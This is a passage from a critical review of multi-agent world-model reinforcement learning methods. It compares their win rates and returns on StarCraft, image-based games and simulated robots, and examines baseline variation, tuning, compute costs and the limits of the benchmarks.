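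| QMIX | No | 20.7 |
| MBVD | Yes | 17.3 |
| MAPPO | No | 17.1 |

A world model alone does not guarantee better results than model-free methods. MBVD, which uses its imagined rollouts only as an extra input to value estimates, did worse than the model-free methods QPLEX and QMIX.

Deihim and colleagues call MATWM's lead over MARIE and MAMBA decisive, which seems fair for MAMBA, but the lead over MARIE is only four points. MATWM was ahead of MARIE on nine of the 12 maps. If the two methods were equally good and each map were a coin toss, MATWM would lead on nine or more about 7% of the time. On the three harder maps, MARIE averaged 40% and MATWM 39%.

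The ranking also depends on when training stops. MATWM often took longer than the other world models to find a winning strategy but then improved faster. An even smaller training budget might therefore have favored MARIE.

### Learning from images

MATWM can also learn from images. Deihim and colleagues tested it on ten image-based tasks from PettingZoo and Melting Pot, two collections of multi-agent games, with 50,000 steps per task. In Pistonball, for example, 20 agents raise and lower pistons to roll a ball across the screen. The table gives median rewards for seven of the tasks, with standard deviations over four runs.

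| Task | MATWM | Best of four model-free methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Pong | 54.5 (25.1) | 11.7 (2.9) |
| Knights Archers Zombies | 1.75 (1.3) | 0.25 (0.3) |
| Pistonball | 92.6 (2.3) | 8.4 (0.0) |
| Coop Mining | 19.0 (4.1) | 9.5 (6.1) |
| Externality Mushrooms | 146.8 (18.5) | 9.2 (9.1) |
| Gift Refinements | 75.0 (25.1) | 23.7 (21.9) |
| Stag Hunt | 7.2 (2.5) | 1.2 (1.0) |

MATWM had the highest median on all ten tasks, and most of the gaps are far larger than the spread. The model-free methods mostly did little better than random play. Deihim and colleagues cite earlier studies of the PettingZoo tasks and estimate that these methods would need nearly a million steps or more to catch up, about 20 times the budget.

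This comparison is strong evidence that a world model can reduce the number of environment steps agents need when they learn from images. It doesn't show which world model is best, because it includes only one. Deihim and colleagues say they found no published image-based versions of the rival systems, although Toledo and Prorok had tested CoDreamer on Melting Pot tasks a year earlier.

### Robots and trains

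World models have had less consistent success outside StarCraft. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared DIMA, MARIE and MAMBA with three model-free methods on simulated robots whose joints they divided among several agents. Each method had a million steps and four runs. The table gives the mean returns, with the best model-free method for each task in the last column.

| Robot | Agents | DIMA | MARIE | MAMBA | Best model-free |
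|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2 | 4,881 | 4,471 | 1,314 | 1,716 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,766 | 1,173 | 1,618 | 1,917 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 6,370 | 4,045 | 2,813 | 3,196 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 6,175 | 2,380 | 3,029 | 3,402 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 5,643 | 1,738 | 1,848 | 2,939 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 3,329 | 2,822 | 124 | 1,135 |
| Walker2d | 3 | 4,084 | 604 | 466 | 1,004 |

DIMA had the highest return on all seven tasks, and MAMBA did worse than the best model-free method on every one. MARIE beat the model-free methods when two agents controlled the robot, but lost to the best of them when there were three or more agents. Some of these losses are within the variation between runs, but on the four-agent Ant, MARIE's return was 744 lower, which is large compared with standard deviations of 136 and 253.

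This pattern is informative because the robot stays the same when more agents control it, whereas larger teams on StarCraft maps usually come with different units and enemies. When the number of agents on HalfCheetah rose from two to six, MARIE's return fell by 57%, DIMA's by 11%, and the best model-free return by 8%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues think MARIE and MAMBA do worse because they predict each agent's observations separately, even though the robot's joints depend strongly on one another. That is plausible, but DIMA differs in other ways too. For example, DIMA predicts the global state and gives it to the critic, while MARIE and MAMBA do not predict the global state.

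The settings may also have hurt the older systems. Zhang, Li and colleagues used the recommended settings from each method's released code. Egorov and Shpilman had developed MAMBA for games with a few discrete actions, not for continuous forces on joints. Poor setup by a rival is a less likely explanation for MARIE's results, because Yang Zhang led the work on both MARIE and DIMA.

MAMBA also lost its advantage as teams grew on Flatland, the train-scheduling task. It was well ahead of model-free learning with 5 trains, less far ahead with 10, and behind with 15. Egorov and Shpilman designed MAMBA to scale with the number of agents, and its messages stay manageable because each train communicates only with its neighbors. Its predictions can still be inaccurate, because with more trains, more of them can block one another, and an error about one train can spoil the predictions for many others.

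The choice of model-free baseline also matters. On two tasks in which a pair of robotic hands opens a door, Zhang, Li and colleagues included HASAC, a method known for learning from relatively little data because it reuses stored experience. After 300,000 steps, HASAC scored 246 and 222, MAMBA scored 225 and 177, and MAPPO scored 66 and 96. If MAMBA had been compared with MAPPO alone, the world model would have seemed far better. DIMA still beat HASAC on both tasks, with 290 and 367.

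### The same method with different scores

MAPPO appears in three of the StarCraft comparisons, and its scores vary widely. The table gives its win rates in percent, with standard deviations.

| Map | Deihim and colleagues (50k steps, median) | Zhang and colleagues (100k steps, median) | Kaplowitz and colleagues (100k steps, mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 18.0 (7.6) | 100.0 (0.0) | 100.0 (0.0) |
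| 2s3z | 13.0 (3.0) | 31.3 (12.9) | 8.0 (2.6) |
| 8m | 38.0 (4.9) | 77.3 (19.5) | 65.7 (33.1) |
| MMM | 0.0 (0.0) | 4.7 (4.5) | 20.7 (17.0) |
| so_many_baneling | 31.0 (7.6) | 43.8 (15.0) | 77.0 (7.2) |

MAPPO's win rate on 2s_vs_1sc went from 18% to 100% with twice as many training steps, so the budget is the obvious explanation for that difference. It can't explain the results on 2s3z, where Kaplowitz and colleagues used twice as many steps as Deihim and colleagues but measured a lower win rate. On so_many_baneling, two teams used the same budget and the same official code but got 44% and 77%.

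Different settings probably explain part of that gap. Zhang and colleagues list one common configuration for MAPPO, while Kaplowitz and colleagues list alternatives for the number of passes over each batch, the clipping range and the use of memory. The version of StarCraft II may also contribute. Kaplowitz and colleagues used version 4.10.0, while Deihim and colleagues used an older one and warn that results can vary slightly between versions.

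Changing the training budget can even reverse a ranking. In experiments by Deihim and colleagues on the 3s_vs_4z map, MAMBA won 4% of its battles after 50,000 steps and MARIE won none. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues on the same map, MARIE won 64% after 100,000 steps and MAMBA won 28%. Win rates on this map seem to rise suddenly during training, so a comparison at a single budget mostly shows which methods have already begun that rise.

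A median shows what a typical run achieves, but it can hide a one-in-four chance of failure that would lower the mean. MARIE's median win rate on 3s_vs_5z was 88.6% over four runs, with a standard deviation of 38.8 points. A spread that large is possible only if one run won less than about 20% of its battles, so the mean must have been about 70%. Deihim and colleagues got a median of 66% with the same budget and MARIE's published settings.

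Testing a team on only a few battles also adds noise. If a team's true win rate is 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with the 10 battles per test that Zhang and colleagues played, 7 with Deihim and colleagues' 50, and 5 with Kaplowitz and colleagues' 100. However, Zhang and colleagues must have averaged several tests, because four runs of 10 battles each can't produce a median such as 84.1%. Averaging reduces the noise, but it can understate the final skill of a team that is still improving.

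Even a single paper can report two different scores for the same method. MATWM's median on so_many_baneling is 86% in the main comparison and 74% in the ablation study, with the same number of steps. This 12-point difference is about as large as MATWM's 13-point lead over MARIE on that map in the main comparison.

Tuning makes small leads even harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues adjusted MARIE's horizon and number of policy updates to suit the map, and on some maps they also changed its reward loss or the policy's inputs. They list only one configuration for MAMBA. Kaplowitz and colleagues used one configuration of MA-JEPA on all maps, so its scores are a better guide to how it would perform on a new map.

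### The computing cost

All these comparisons count only steps in the real environment, although imagined steps also take computation. For teams of up to three agents, each round of MATWM's policy training starts 512 rollouts of 16 steps, or 8,192 imagined steps. Over 49,000 rounds, that comes to about 400 million imagined steps per agent, or 8,000 for every real step. Yu and colleagues' model-free MAPPO runs of 10 million steps on SMAC used a fortieth as many steps, all of them real.

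Whether a world model saves time overall depends on how long a real step takes. Suppose a world model needs 100,000 real steps and 40 hours of computing, while a model-free method needs a million real steps and 5 hours. The world model saves 900,000 steps but adds 35 hours of computing, so it finishes sooner only if a real step takes longer than 0.14 seconds. A fast simulator running many games in parallel can easily take less time than that per step, but a robot that has to move an arm and reset the scene usually takes longer.

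Memory can be a harder limit than time. MARIE has no scores on the two-handed tasks because it ran out of memory on the single RTX 4090 graphics card that Zhang, Li and colleagues used. Each hand has 26 degrees of freedom. If each degree of freedom becomes a separate action token, as the MARIE paper suggests for continuous actions, an agent needs 43 tokens per step instead of 18. The resources needed for full attention grow with the square of the sequence length, so they would be almost six times as great.

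MARIE might have learned these tasks with a shorter horizon or a GPU with more memory. Zhang, Li and colleagues fixed the horizon at 15 for all world models to keep the comparison fair, whereas MARIE's own StarCraft experiments used shorter rollouts when memory was tight.

Newer systems also tend to be bigger. MA-JEPA represents each agent's situation with 6,144 numbers, against 1,536 in DMAWM, and Kaplowitz and colleagues ran their experiments on A100 data-center GPUs. Since the two systems score about the same on StarCraft, DMAWM may be the better choice where computing power is limited. Comparing win rates after equal computing time would settle this, but Kaplowitz and colleagues matched only the number of real steps.

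### What success on SMAC proves

High win rates on SMAC are also weaker evidence of coordination than they seem. Ellis and colleagues introduced SMACv2 because, on several of the original maps, agents that repeated memorized action sequences did as well as agents that used their observations.

Fixed starting positions probably help world models in particular. If a battle lasts 50 steps, a budget of 100,000 steps covers 2,000 battles, and on SMAC they all start the same way. The model therefore trains on many examples of the few situations that matter, and imagined rollouts start from those situations. Random teams would spread the data much more thinly. Five units drawn from three types can form 21 different teams, so each would appear in about 95 of the 2,000 battles on average, and starting positions would vary as well.

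Testing on SMACv2 would show whether the advantage holds across this variety. MARIE, MATWM and MA-JEPA came out after SMACv2, but their developers tested them on the original maps. Kaplowitz and colleagues say they chose their maps to allow direct comparison with earlier world models. That is reasonable for a single paper, but if every team does the same, the field will keep testing on the old benchmark.

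A check that needs fewer resources would be to train a second team in the same world model and give its agents only their identity and the time step. If this team won as often as the normal one, the map would not test whether agents can use what they observe.

Scores on the original benchmark are also nearing the maximum. On five of the eight maps in the comparison by Kaplowitz and colleagues, the best method won more than 90% of its battles. Deihim and colleagues cut the training budget, which separates the methods again, but this rewards fast learning on maps that are already easy and tests little of the harder coordination.

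The robot results avoid some of these problems, but DIMA's robots exist only in simulators, where steps are easy to collect. Saving real steps would matter most on physical robots. These would also be harder to model, because their sensors are noisy, their motors respond with a delay, and their parts wear out while the agents are still learning.
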